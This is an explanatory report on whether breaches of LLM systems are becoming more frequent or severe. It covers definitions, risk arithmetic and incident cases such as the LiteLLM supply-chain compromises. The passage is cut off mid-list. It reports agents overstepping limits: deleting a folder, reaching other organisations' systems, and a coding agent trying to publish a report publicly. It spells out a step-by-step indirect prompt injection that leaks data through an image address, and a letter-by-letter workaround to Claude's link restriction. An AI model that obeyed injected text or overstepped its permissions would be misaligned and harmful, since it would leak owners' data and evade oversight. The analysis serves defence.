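# Are breaches of large language model systems becoming more frequent and more severe?

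## What counts as a breach of a language model system

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are products built on LLMs. An LLM system is the whole product or service: the model, the software around it, the data it stores, and the accounts and outside services it connects to. Companies have linked these systems to mailboxes, document stores, source code and payment systems, and many people now forecast that breaches of them will become more frequent and more damaging. Regulators, security companies and researchers use "breach" and "incident" for quite different sets of events, so testing that forecast requires some care with these terms.

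### The parts of an LLM system

In an invented example, a machine-parts wholesaler with 300 employees buys an email assistant from a software vendor. A saleswoman asks the assistant what delivery date the company promised Petersen. The model wasn't trained on her mailbox, so the assistant's software puts together one long text for it. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions, such as to be polite and never send mail without asking. It then includes notes from the assistant's memory, which holds facts from earlier sessions, and retrieved documents, which are emails and files that a search found relevant. Her question comes last. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a further search for "Petersen". The software runs that search through a connector, which is a link to another service, adds the results to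 the text and runs the model again.

A program that works in this loop is an agent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term for a program in which the model picks the tools and their results shape its next step. Many agents load their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets them call tools from other publishers.

The connector accesses the mail server with a credential, typically an access token, which is a string of characters that works like a password for one service. The assistant also keeps logs of questions, searches and actions, which can include copies of the private mail that passed through it. Another supplier probably runs the model for the vendor, and strangers may have written half the software packages.

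In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain. Their list covers much the same parts: permissions, memory, tools and their versions, accessible data, supply-chain dependencies and logs. They add that an agent combines tools and data sources while it runs, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Logs are therefore often the only way to find out what happened, but they may not be kept long enough. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and an attacker who gradually plants false memories may go unnoticed for longer.

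*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats, looks instead at the boundaries between an agent and the people, other agents, tools and environment it interacts with. At each boundary, information, authority or stored state crosses from one zone of trust into another. The difference between information and authority matters in practice. A leak of the wholesaler's system prompt shows an outsider the vendor's instructions, which is embarrassing and perhaps useful for a later attack, but a leak of the token lets the outsider read the mailbox. The British government's guidance *AI Insights* warns that internal systems are open to attack as well as public chatbots, so restricting the assistant to staff doesn't help much.

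### From flaw to breach

Suppose the assistant displays the images in an email by fetching them from whatever web address the email specifies. An attacker could use this flaw to steal text from the mailbox, because a web address can contain that text. The European Union's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, calls any such weakness that a threat can exploit a "vulnerability". A CVE, which is an entry in the public list of known software flaws, records the weakness whether or not anyone has exploited it.

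A researcher sends an email to her own test account, and the assistant treats text in it as instructions and leaks a dummy file. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when, as here, the text is in content that the model reads. This is a demonstrated exploit, an attack that works on a real product but has no known victim. A criminal then sends the same email to the wholesaler's accounts department, but a filter on outgoing traffic stops the leak. Under NIS2 this is a near miss, an event that could have compromised data but did not. A week later the criminal gets around the filter and obtains the customer list.

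A breach occurs when a person or program actually reads, changes, destroys or takes data or systems without authorisation, so only the last event is a breach. If the criminal then sends the customers forged invoices and some pay, their loss is realised harm, meaning a consequence that a real party suffers.

Catalogues of AI incidents often mix these stages. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, separate them in a collection of 487 public disclosures. They class EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by crafted email, as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer, even though the paper on it has "real-world" in its title. But they count one research demonstration as realised, which ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 users who had never consented. Wang and colleagues define an "agent incident" more broadly. An agent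 must take an action through a tool that causes harm or achieves an attacker's goal against a victim, but a demonstration on a shipped product qualifies. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as one in which it could.

Definitions of "breach" vary just as much. The definition in the GDPR, the European data protection law, is broad. According to *Personal data breaches* (2025), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), it covers the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration, destruction or disclosure of personal data. The telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a large yearly study of security incidents, uses a much narrower definition. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) requires confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, "not just potential exposure", and classes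 everything else that compromises data or systems as an incident. The American standards body NIST, according to IEEE's *Data Breach*, defines a breach as loss of control, compromise, or unauthorised disclosure or acquisition of personal data. The theft of a price list containing no personal data would therefore be a breach under Verizon's definition but not under the other two.

In one of the EDPB's examples, ransomware encrypts the records of a hospital, which has to cancel or postpone operations, but analysis of the logs confirms that no data left the hospital. Under the GDPR, this is a breach serious enough that the hospital must tell both the regulator and the patients, whereas under Verizon's definition it is an incident rather than a breach.

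### Target, channel and overstep

If thieves break into the vendor of the wholesaler's email assistant and copy its customers' access tokens, they can use the wholesaler's tokens to read 300 mailboxes without sending the model any input. The LLM system is the target here, as it is when an attacker uses prompt injection to make the assistant harm the company. Because the thieves came in through the vendor, this is also a supply-chain compromise, a breach that reaches its victims through a supplier's software, package or tokens.

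A salesman who is about to join a competitor asks the assistant to find every contract he can open and email them all to his private address. The assistant follows his instructions and stays within his permissions, but he was allowed to read the contracts, not to take them. The system has served as a channel for the theft. An outsider who had stolen the salesman's password could use it in the same way to find valuable files quickly.

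The channel case can also happen without malice, as when a clerk who finds the company's assistant slow pastes a customer list into a free public chatbot. Using AI tools without the employer's approval is called shadow AI. The Dutch data protection authority, in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Caution* (2024), treated such cases as data breaches because the chatbot's provider could gain unauthorised access to the data. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* adds that the provider may also train on what the clerk typed and so make it available to others. After a leak at the municipality of Eindhoven, the authority told the press it had counted dozens of these reports in a single year, according to NL Times' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns of rising AI chatbot data leaks*. In all such cases the chatbot worked as its maker intended, so a better-defended model would not have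 prevented them. It is less clear whether Verizon's definition covers the clerk, because its figures on shadow AI come from software that flags breaches of company policy, and a flagged upload does not confirm that data was disclosed.

In the last case, the office manager asks the assistant to clear out mail older than two years. A shared folder of long-running orders matches the search, and the assistant deletes it. There is no attacker, but the agent oversteps. It is unclear whether it acts without authorisation, because its token allows deletion and the manager did ask for a clean-up. The test should probably be what the owner of the data had agreed to. If the credential decided the question, an agent whose credential allowed every action could never commit a breach.

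Of the incidents that Wang and colleagues judged eligible for study, 72 caused real-world harm, and 62 of those had no attacker. In those 62, the agent was carrying out its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test that shared a database with the live site. The ratio cannot show that attackers are a minor cause of breaches in general, because the study's definition leaves out thefts in which no agent acted. Conventional security reporting handles incidents without an attacker badly because, as Pustozerova and colleagues observe, it assumes that an attacker exploits a flaw and an operator suffers for it.

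Overstepping can also affect other organisations' systems. If the assistant used a saved login to enter a customer's ordering portal, it would look much like a break-in to the customer, even though nobody had told the assistant to do it. Pustozerova and colleagues cite recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went outside their intended bounds and gained access to other organisations' systems. These incidents count as oversteps because the limits that failed were those of the LLM system.

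### Attacks that merely use AI

Headlines often also include AI-enabled attacks, in which the attacker uses AI and the target may be any computer. In Verizon's report, 31% of recent data breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, with or without AI, but ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) ties that figure to AI in its title. Verizon reports separately on attackers' use of generative AI, and most of the AI-assisted malware it describes relied on well-known techniques.

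If a criminal uses a chatbot to write an email that tricks the wholesaler's bookkeeper into revealing the password to an ordinary payroll program, the criminal has breached the payroll program, not a language model system. Such attacks may be a growing problem, but they fall outside this forecast. The incident becomes relevant if the same password opens the bookkeeper's email assistant and the criminal uses it.

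Five definitions, on their wording, sort six events at the wholesaler as follows, assuming that all the mail and files contain personal data:

| Event | Breach of an LLM system | GDPR breach | Verizon breach | OECD "AI incident" | "Agent incident" of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher leaks a dummy file from her test account | No | No | No | No (hazard) | Yes |
| Filter stops the criminal's injected email | No | No | No | No (hazard) | No |
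| Thieves read mailboxes with tokens from the vendor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No (no agent acted) |
| Salesman has the assistant mail him the contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant deletes the folder of orders | Yes | Yes | No (incident) | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal uses a chatbot to phish a payroll password and copies the payroll | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the salesman's theft counts as a breach under every definition. Two observers using different definitions could watch the same company for a year and disagree about whether its breaches had increased.

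### Three claims inside one forecast

"Breaches will get worse" can mean that there will be more breaches in total, more breaches per system in use, or more damage per breach. If *N* systems are in use, each has an average of *r* breaches a year, and each breach does an average of *s* in damage, then there are *N* × *r* breaches a year, which do *N* × *r* × *s* in damage.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the email assistant in its first year, and 20 breaches cost an average of €50,000 each. The next year, 10,000 companies use it, and 80 breaches cost an average of €20,000 each. Breaches have quadrupled and total damage has risen from €1 million to €1.6 million, but the rate has fallen from 2 breaches per hundred companies to 0.8, and the average cost per breach has also fallen. An insurer or a regulator has reason to worry about the totals, while a company deciding whether to buy the assistant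 should care about the rate, *r*, and the average cost, *s*. Breaches can also become fewer but far worse. NIS2 defines risk as the magnitude of a loss combined with its likelihood, so a reader told only that "the risk is rising" can't tell which of the two has changed.

The rate of breaches depends on what we choose to divide the count by. If each assistant handles ten times as many tasks as it did a year ago, breaches per assistant can rise while breaches per task fall.

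Breach counts also change for reasons unrelated to security. Dutch organisations reported 37,839 data breaches in 2024, almost 50% more than in 2023, and the regulator attributed the increase to a new rule that let them report several breaches at once, according to Metro's *AI vergroot gevaren van phishing en cyberaanvallen, waarschuwt AP* (2026). In 2025 the total rose by about 4%, to 39,407. According to Security.NL's *AP ontving 39.000 meldingen van datalekken, zorgelijke stijging account takeovers* (2026), more than 25,000 of those reports concerned letters, often with the wrong address, while reports of cyberattacks rose from 1,500 to 2,400. The small rise in the total therefore hid a 60% increase in reports of cyberattacks, which are what most people think of as breaches.

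The definition of a single breach can determine whether an attack adds to the frequency or the severity of breaches. If thieves copy a vendor's access tokens and read the mail of 200 client companies, the attack could be recorded as one breach with 200 victims or 200 breaches with one victim each. Kumar and colleagues give a whole campaign one record, however many victims it had. That is a reasonable way to avoid double counting, but a year in which attackers switched from single companies to shared suppliers could show few breaches even if many companies were affected.

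## Why wider use and data access could raise the toll

The argument that breaches will get worse is mostly arithmetic. The breach rate *r* depends on how often somebody attacks a system and how often the attack works. If *N* systems each face *a* attempts a year, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

breaches = *N* × *a* × *p*

and the expected damage is that number times *s*, the average damage per breach. Wider use raises *N*, and probably *a* as well, since criminals have more reason to perfect a trick that works on more targets. Access to more data raises *s*, and it may also attract more attempts. Better defences lower *p*. Anyone who forecasts a rising toll is betting that *N*, *a* and *s* will together grow faster than *p* shrinks.

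### The arithmetic with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 companies use an email assistant like the wholesaler's, criminals attack each one 50 times a year, and 0.2% of the attempts succeed, causing 100 breaches. A year later, 2,000 companies use it and criminals attack each one 100 times, but the vendor has improved its defences and only 0.05% of attempts succeed. The total is still 100 breaches, but the rate per company has halved. In the last column of the table, the vendor has also connected the assistant to the companies' document stores, so each breach reaches three times as many records.

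| | First year | Second year | Second year, triple the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts per system | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Breaches | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Breaches per 100 systems | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Records reached per breach | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Records reached in total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
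| Records reached per system in use | 100 | 50 | 150 |

The number of breaches is the same in all three columns. But the average company can expect to lose 100 records a year in the first column and 150 in the last, even though its breach rate has halved.

A breach of three times as many records may not cost three times as much. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) cites two estimates from ordinary data breaches. Cost grows with the number of records to the power of 0.76 in the estimate for breaches of moderate size, and to the power of 0.3 in the estimate that includes very large breaches. Tripling the records would then multiply the cost of a breach by about 2.3 or 1.4. If the rate of breaches also halved, a company's expected loss would be about 15% higher than in the first year on the 0.76 estimate and about 30% lower on the 0.3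 estimate.

So far the model assumes an attacker, but an agent can also expose or delete data in the course of an ordinary task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a near miss with the company's own coding agent. The agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, until an automated check stopped it. If each system carries out *u* tasks a year, and each task has a probability *q* of causing a breach with no attacker involved, the full model is

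breaches = *N* × (*a* × *p* + *u* × *q*).

Better defences against criminals would not prevent breaches caused by accident. If one task in 200,000 causes such a breach, the 1,000 assistants would add 5 breaches in the first year by carrying out 1,000 tasks each. The 2,000 assistants would add 50 in the second year by carrying out 5,000 tasks each.

The model's terms are also probably linked, though it treats them as separate. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) compared breaches at American stock-market companies of different sizes. By its estimates, a company with ten times the market value suffers breaches about four times as often, and its largest breaches are between four and five times as large. Market value is only a rough measure of how much data a company holds, but if the same pattern holds for LLM systems,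 connecting one to more data raises both *a* and *s*.

### How an email becomes an instruction

An indirect prompt injection against the wholesaler might go like this:

1. A criminal sends the sales department an email asking about a gearbox. Below the question, in white letters on a white background, the email tells the assistant to look up the customer price list and put it into the web address of an image.
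2. The next morning the saleswoman asks the assistant to summarise her new mail.
3. The software fetches the email and pastes all of it, white letters included, into the long text that it sends to the model.
4. The model replies with a request to search for the price list. The software runs the search with the wholesaler's own access token and adds the result to the text.
5. The model writes a summary that ends with an image link. The saleswoman's screen fetches the image, and the criminal's server records the address, which contains the price list.

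She has clicked on nothing, and the criminal has never logged in.

The weak point is step 3, where the criminal's words join the same text as the vendor's instructions. Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name to the database separately so that it never runs the name as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that language models have no such cure. A model receives one sequence of tokens (fragments of text, not access tokens) and predicts the next one. The system prompt, the saleswoman's question and the criminal's email are all part of that sequence. Developers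 can mark the email as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, which makes the attack less likely to work but not impossible.

David C therefore treats the problem as a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker can trick into using privileges the attacker lacks. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, puts prompt injection in the same class. A conventional deputy can be repaired, but David C thinks a language model is confusable by nature. *p* might still be very small, but a careful designer has to assume some injection will eventually work and ask what the attacker could do next.

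### The lethal trifecta

The attack on the wholesaler depended on private data, text from a stranger and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named this combination and argued that removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Without private data, the assistant has nothing to leak. If it can't send data out, the email may still fool it, but it can't pass on the price list.

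An email assistant can read private data, receive text from strangers and send data out, so it meets all three conditions for this kind of theft from the start. In other systems, a new connector can supply whatever is missing. Suppose the wholesaler has a second assistant that only searches internal documents, and somebody adds web search. The search brings in pages written by strangers, and it can also send data out because a search query can carry text. A manager who approves connectors one at a time could easily miss the danger, since the document assistant was safe from this kind of theft and web search is harmless on its own. The number of possible routes for theft also grows faster than the number of connectors. Two private sources, two sources of strangers' text and two ways to send data out make eight combinations, and one more of each makes 27.

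Willison worries about MCP in particular because it encourages users to mix tools from different publishers. In one exploit he describes, a single MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub could read private code, read public issues that anyone can write, and publish changes. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases that researchers had found in their products, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. But a vendor can't do this for tools that its customer has combined.

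It can also be hard to block every route by which stolen data could leave. Willison (2026) recounts how Ayush Paul got around a rule in Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. This stopped an attacker from having it build an address out of stolen data. Paul instead made a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the model to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter. From the order of its requests, he learned the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

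The trifecta covers only data theft through the model. An attacker could use an email to make an agent delete the order folder without having any way to send data out, and thieves with stolen access tokens can take data without fooling the model.

### How far one breach can reach

Once an injection has worked, the assistant's permissions determine how much damage the attacker can do. David C advises developers to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. The wholesaler can lose one mailbox if the token opens only the saleswoman's, but 300 if it opens everyone's. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that ranks security risks, has a category called "excessive agency" for systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than is safe. It rose from sixth to third in this year's list of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest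 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking reflects practitioners' opinions, so it is weak evidence that permissions have grown broader.

Users widen permissions to save themselves trouble. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had written rules that let it run practically any command without asking. Connectors can also return too much data. Singh and colleagues describe an old fault in web services, which often send more data than the screen displays. An ordinary program may never show the extra data, but an LLM system can paste it into the text the model works from, where an attacker can exploit it through an injected instruction.

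Memory makes a breach last longer. Invicti, which sells security software, points out that an injection written to an assistant's memory affects every later session that uses that memory. Memory also makes the trifecta harder to avoid, because a criminal's text can enter during a session that contains no private data and take effect a week later in one that does.

### Losses that arrive together

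Broad permissions increase the damage a breach does within one company, and a breach can also spread to many companies through a shared supplier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% and warns that a flaw in one provider's model could quickly reach every application built on it. Using several providers may help less than expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, and so may share weaknesses.

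Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, about 10 companies are breached in an average year, and years with more than 20 breaches come less than once in five centuries. If all 1,000 companies instead rely on one supplier, which has a 1% chance each year of a breach that reaches every customer, the average is still 10 a year, but all 1,000 are breached together about once a century. Someone who watched these companies for a decade would have a 90% chance of seeing no breaches and might conclude that they were safe.

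Sharing a supplier therefore changes how breaches cluster, without by itself raising the expected number. Clustering matters a great deal to insurers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports the view of an executive at the insurance broker Aon that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one client but can't easily price a failure that hits many clients through the same AI provider. The clients can't solve this problem individually either. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on British financial regulation, observes that each firm's choice of a popular model can be reasonable even when the combined choices create a shared vulnerability.

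This worry may be partly overdone, because products built on the same model differ in their permissions and filters, so a flaw in the model won't become a breach in all of them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that companies already share a few operating systems, cloud hosts and antivirus suppliers, and that AI might add variety if people instructed it to vary its work. A large supplier can also afford better security than most of its customers, although it is a much more attractive target.

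### Averages dominated by a few large events

In a 2015 study by Wheatley and colleagues, breaches of more than 50,000 records made up less than 10% of events but over 99% of all the records breached. They fitted these large breaches with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of breaches larger than *x* is proportional to *x* to the power of −α. A smaller α means that extremely large breaches make up a greater share, and the estimate of α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015.

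If we take α = 0.5 for simplicity, breaches above four million records are about half as common as breaches above one million. Because size quadruples while frequency only halves, the larger breaches contribute more to the total. Without an upper limit, the average would be infinite. In practice, the largest existing store of data sets a limit, which the study puts at about 200 million records in 2015.

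At α = 0.5, the study's formula for the average reduces to the square root of the product of the smallest and largest breach sizes. If those are 50,000 and 200 million records, the average is 3.2 million, while the median is only about 190,000. Doubling the upper limit to 400 million raises the average by 41%, to 4.5 million, and the median by about 1%. When companies connect data stores that used to be separate to a single assistant, they raise the largest possible loss, so the average can climb while the typical breach barely changes. This is probably the most worrying way in which data access could raise the toll.

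The number of people notified of a breach varies widely from year to year, depending on whether there are "mega-breaches". The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* counted 3,322 compromises in the United States in 2025, 5% more than in 2024, but the number of notices to victims fell by 79% because there were no mega-breaches. Mega-breaches returned in the first half of 2026, which produced more notices than all of 2025, according to the center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026).

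Even with thousands of ordinary breaches to study, researchers disagreed about the trend. Schneier, in *Evidence Shows Data Breaches Not Increasing*, quotes a study that found no significant growth in the frequency or size of American breaches over ten years. Using overlapping data, Wheatley and colleagues found in 2015 that large breaches were growing in size but not in frequency, and in 2019 that outside hacks were growing in both size and frequency. LLM systems have a much shorter record, so a few large events could distort any apparent trend in either direction. Heavy-tailed losses are worst for insurers when their clients share suppliers. The 2019 paper describes a "non-diversification trap", in which taking on more clients doesn't make an insurer safer because its largest losses tend to occur together.

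### What pushes the other way

Narrower permissions can lower both *p* and *s*. David C recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't open the price list. But the saleswoman may want the assistant to check the stranger's order against that list. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT instead restricts outgoing requests. Willison likes it because it seems to use fixed rules, which injected text can't alter. But it removes some functionality, and OpenAI's head of security said it wasn't meant for everyone.

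Asking users to confirm each risky action should also help, but people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced the command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check, and the testers, who had none of their own files at stake, may have been more careless than employees would be. Still, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so confirmation probably works better for a few important decisions than for every step.

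Models that better resist attacks lower *p* directly. Anthropic reports that, in a test it commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its recent models with the automated check on. The attacks were tuned to an older model. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he isn't sure any such check could stop a software package whose instructions include a plausible set-up step that runs a malicious program.

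Willison also argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade, because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. He is right about a determined attacker with one chosen victim. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Across all systems, though, cutting *p* from 10% to 1% prevents nine in ten breaches unless attackers try more often. Repeated failures can also reveal an attacker, which is why David C wants companies to log failed tool calls.

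Companies also learn from breaches. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and David C says that it is now rare in websites because a decade of leaks led to safer defaults. He fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches before companies learn to prevent it. Since prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query, they would have to learn from those breaches how to set permissions and design systems. Companies can start learning earlier if they report near misses, which a list of accidents would omit. Wheatley and colleagues give the example of the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant, which happened to keep one external power line after the 2011 tsunami and so avoided the kind of blackout that its sister plant suffered. They also cite research suggesting that the cost of breaches had not risen even as attacks got worse, presumably because companies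 had become better at limiting the damage.

Defenders may already be having some success against prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP ranks it first among LLM risks, although it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this gap to security teams' efforts to stop it. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because criminals have easier ways to break in or victims fail to notice the attacks.

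### What would have to hold for the total to fall

The number of breaches by attackers falls only if *p* shrinks faster than *N* × *a* grows. In the invented example, both *N* and *a* doubled, so *p* had to fall by three-quarters to keep the number of breaches level. If each breach also does three times the damage, *p* must fall by more than eleven-twelfths, from 0.2% to below 0.017%, for total damage to drop. The number of tasks rose tenfold, so the number of accidents would fall only if the chance of an accident per task fell by more than 90%.

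Attackers will also adapt to defenses. As *p* falls, some will give up and others will automate their attempts, and it is hard to predict which response will be larger. The study that Schneier quotes suggests that the "Red Queen" hypothesis from biology, in which rivals keep adapting to each other and neither gains ground, may explain its flat trend.

Halving *s* lowers the expected damage as much as halving both *p* and *q*. Narrower permissions are therefore probably the safest choice for a company that can't tell which kind of breach it will face, because they also limit the damage from accidents and stolen access tokens. Even a model that resisted every injection would sometimes make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder.

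## Break-ins and leaks caused by outsiders and suppliers

In most of the well-documented breaches of LLM systems by outsiders, the intruders found an open database, guessed a password or stole an access token, and didn't need to trick the model. The same methods work against companies that don't use AI. Prompt injection, the attack specific to language models, has produced many demonstrated exploits but very few known victims.

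### Ordinary flaws around the model

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of strangers' conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the leak to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user information from a cache, a fast temporary store. The servers reused a shared pool of connections to the cache. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed on the connection and went to the next request, even if that request came from a different user. Usually this caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the right type, the software accepted it as valid.

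The leak grew at 1 a.m. that day, when OpenAI made a server change that caused many more cancelled requests. OpenAI later found that the bug might also have exposed payment information, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window. It believes that very few of these people's details reached a stranger, because the stranger would have had to open a misdirected email or visit the subscription page during those hours. The breach involved neither an attacker nor the model, and any website with user accounts and a cache could have had the same bug.

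In January 2025, soon after the R1 model made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek's public websites. They mapped about 30 internet-facing addresses, most of which looked harmless, then checked the same servers for services in less usual places. Within minutes they found a database that had no password and ran any command a visitor typed into a browser. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January onwards, with users' chats and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

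Fortune (2025) reported the discovery as a massive exposure. The million log entries can't be read as a count of people affected, because one conversation can produce many entries and some entries concerned the company's internal operations. Wiz deliberately ran no intrusive queries, so it didn't establish how many users' chats were in the table. It is also unclear from Wiz's account whether criminals had found the data first, though they may well have, since the researchers needed only minutes to find it.

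The maker of McDonald's hiring chatbot seems to have defended the model well but overlooked a weak password. Many McDonald's franchisees screen job applicants through McHire, a website where applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot from Paradox.ai. Two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, first tried prompt injection, which failed, according to HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail*. They then guessed the password to an old test account, which was "123456". This exposed 64 million records, including applicants' names, email addresses and phone numbers (Krebs on Security, 2025). Paradox.ai said that nobody had logged in to the account since 2019 and that its yearly security tests had missed it. The company had also passed two demanding security audits in 2019.

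According to Paradox.ai, the researchers were the only outsiders who used the account, and they viewed and downloaded just five chats that contained applicants' information. A thief could have taken up to 64 million records, the figure that news reports led with. Anyone comparing the severity of breaches has to decide whether to count the records exposed or the records taken.

Krebs on Security then found evidence in collections of stolen passwords that malware had copied hundreds of passwords from the device of a Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam in June 2025. One was a seven-digit number that he had at some point used for the accounts of several large customers, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. The malware also took a login cookie for the company's central sign-on system that was due to expire in December 2025. Paradox.ai says few of the passwords still worked. It is unclear whether anyone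 used those that did to reach applicants' data.

### Stolen tokens

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. In 2025 it belonged to the software company Salesloft, and many companies had connected it to Salesforce, a service that stores customer records and support requests. Between 8 and 18 August that year, thieves used access tokens stolen from Drift to export data from those companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence group, which publicised the campaign later that month, said it had potentially affected more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, confirmed that they had lost data.

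The thieves had first entered Salesloft's GitHub account months before they used the tokens. They did not need to send the chatbot a message. The theft was similar to the one from the wholesaler's vendor but much larger, and even perfect defenses on the companies' own networks would not have prevented it. The thieves also searched the stolen support requests for passwords and keys that customers had pasted into them, which could have led to further breaches.

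A similar breach hit the web-hosting company Vercel in April 2026. According to PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker*, thieves used the credential of an employee at Context AI, an AI tool maker, to get into Vercel through a connection with permissions set to "Allow All". Someone then offered Vercel customers' credentials for sale on a criminal forum for $2 million. PointGuard AI sells AI security, so its short summaries are better treated as leads than as settled facts. The asking price is also a poor measure of damage, because a seller can ask for more than anyone will pay.

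### The two LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that lets a company's software call models from many providers through one interface. The security company Socket counts about 23 million downloads a week. A gateway needs a key for each provider, so a thief who gets into one installation can often take several keys.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process. SOCRadar, a security company, traces the attack back to a credential that had been replaced but not fully revoked. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the poisoned versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

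PyPI blocked the two compromised versions of LiteLLM, an AI proxy, after about 40 minutes. The attack might have lasted longer if the malware had worked better. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*, the attack came to light when the package crashed inside a code editor, and Callum McMahon of Futuresearch found that somebody had tampered with both versions.

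The attack reached many companies in those forty minutes. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Two other security companies, CloudSEK and SOCRadar, also estimate that the attack exposed about 2,500 organisations. These estimates may all rest on the same stolen data, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A company's domain in the archive suggests that the thieves took a secret connected with it, but that secret may have expired or never been used. Hudson Rock's analysis also came five months after the theft, so an estimate of the damage made in April would have rested on much less evidence.

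LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process, with isolated environments and stricter checks. On 21 October, attackers poisoned a release again. In March they had gone around the release process and uploaded packages directly to PyPI, but this time they took control of the process itself. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the attack back to a mistake in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* relays the steps from the company's analysis:

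1. On 27 May, a configuration file went into a public code repository with the master key to an experimental platform for agents inside it. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and take a GitHub token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to all its code.
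3. The attacker used this access to run build jobs that leaked more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with the right to maintain the project.
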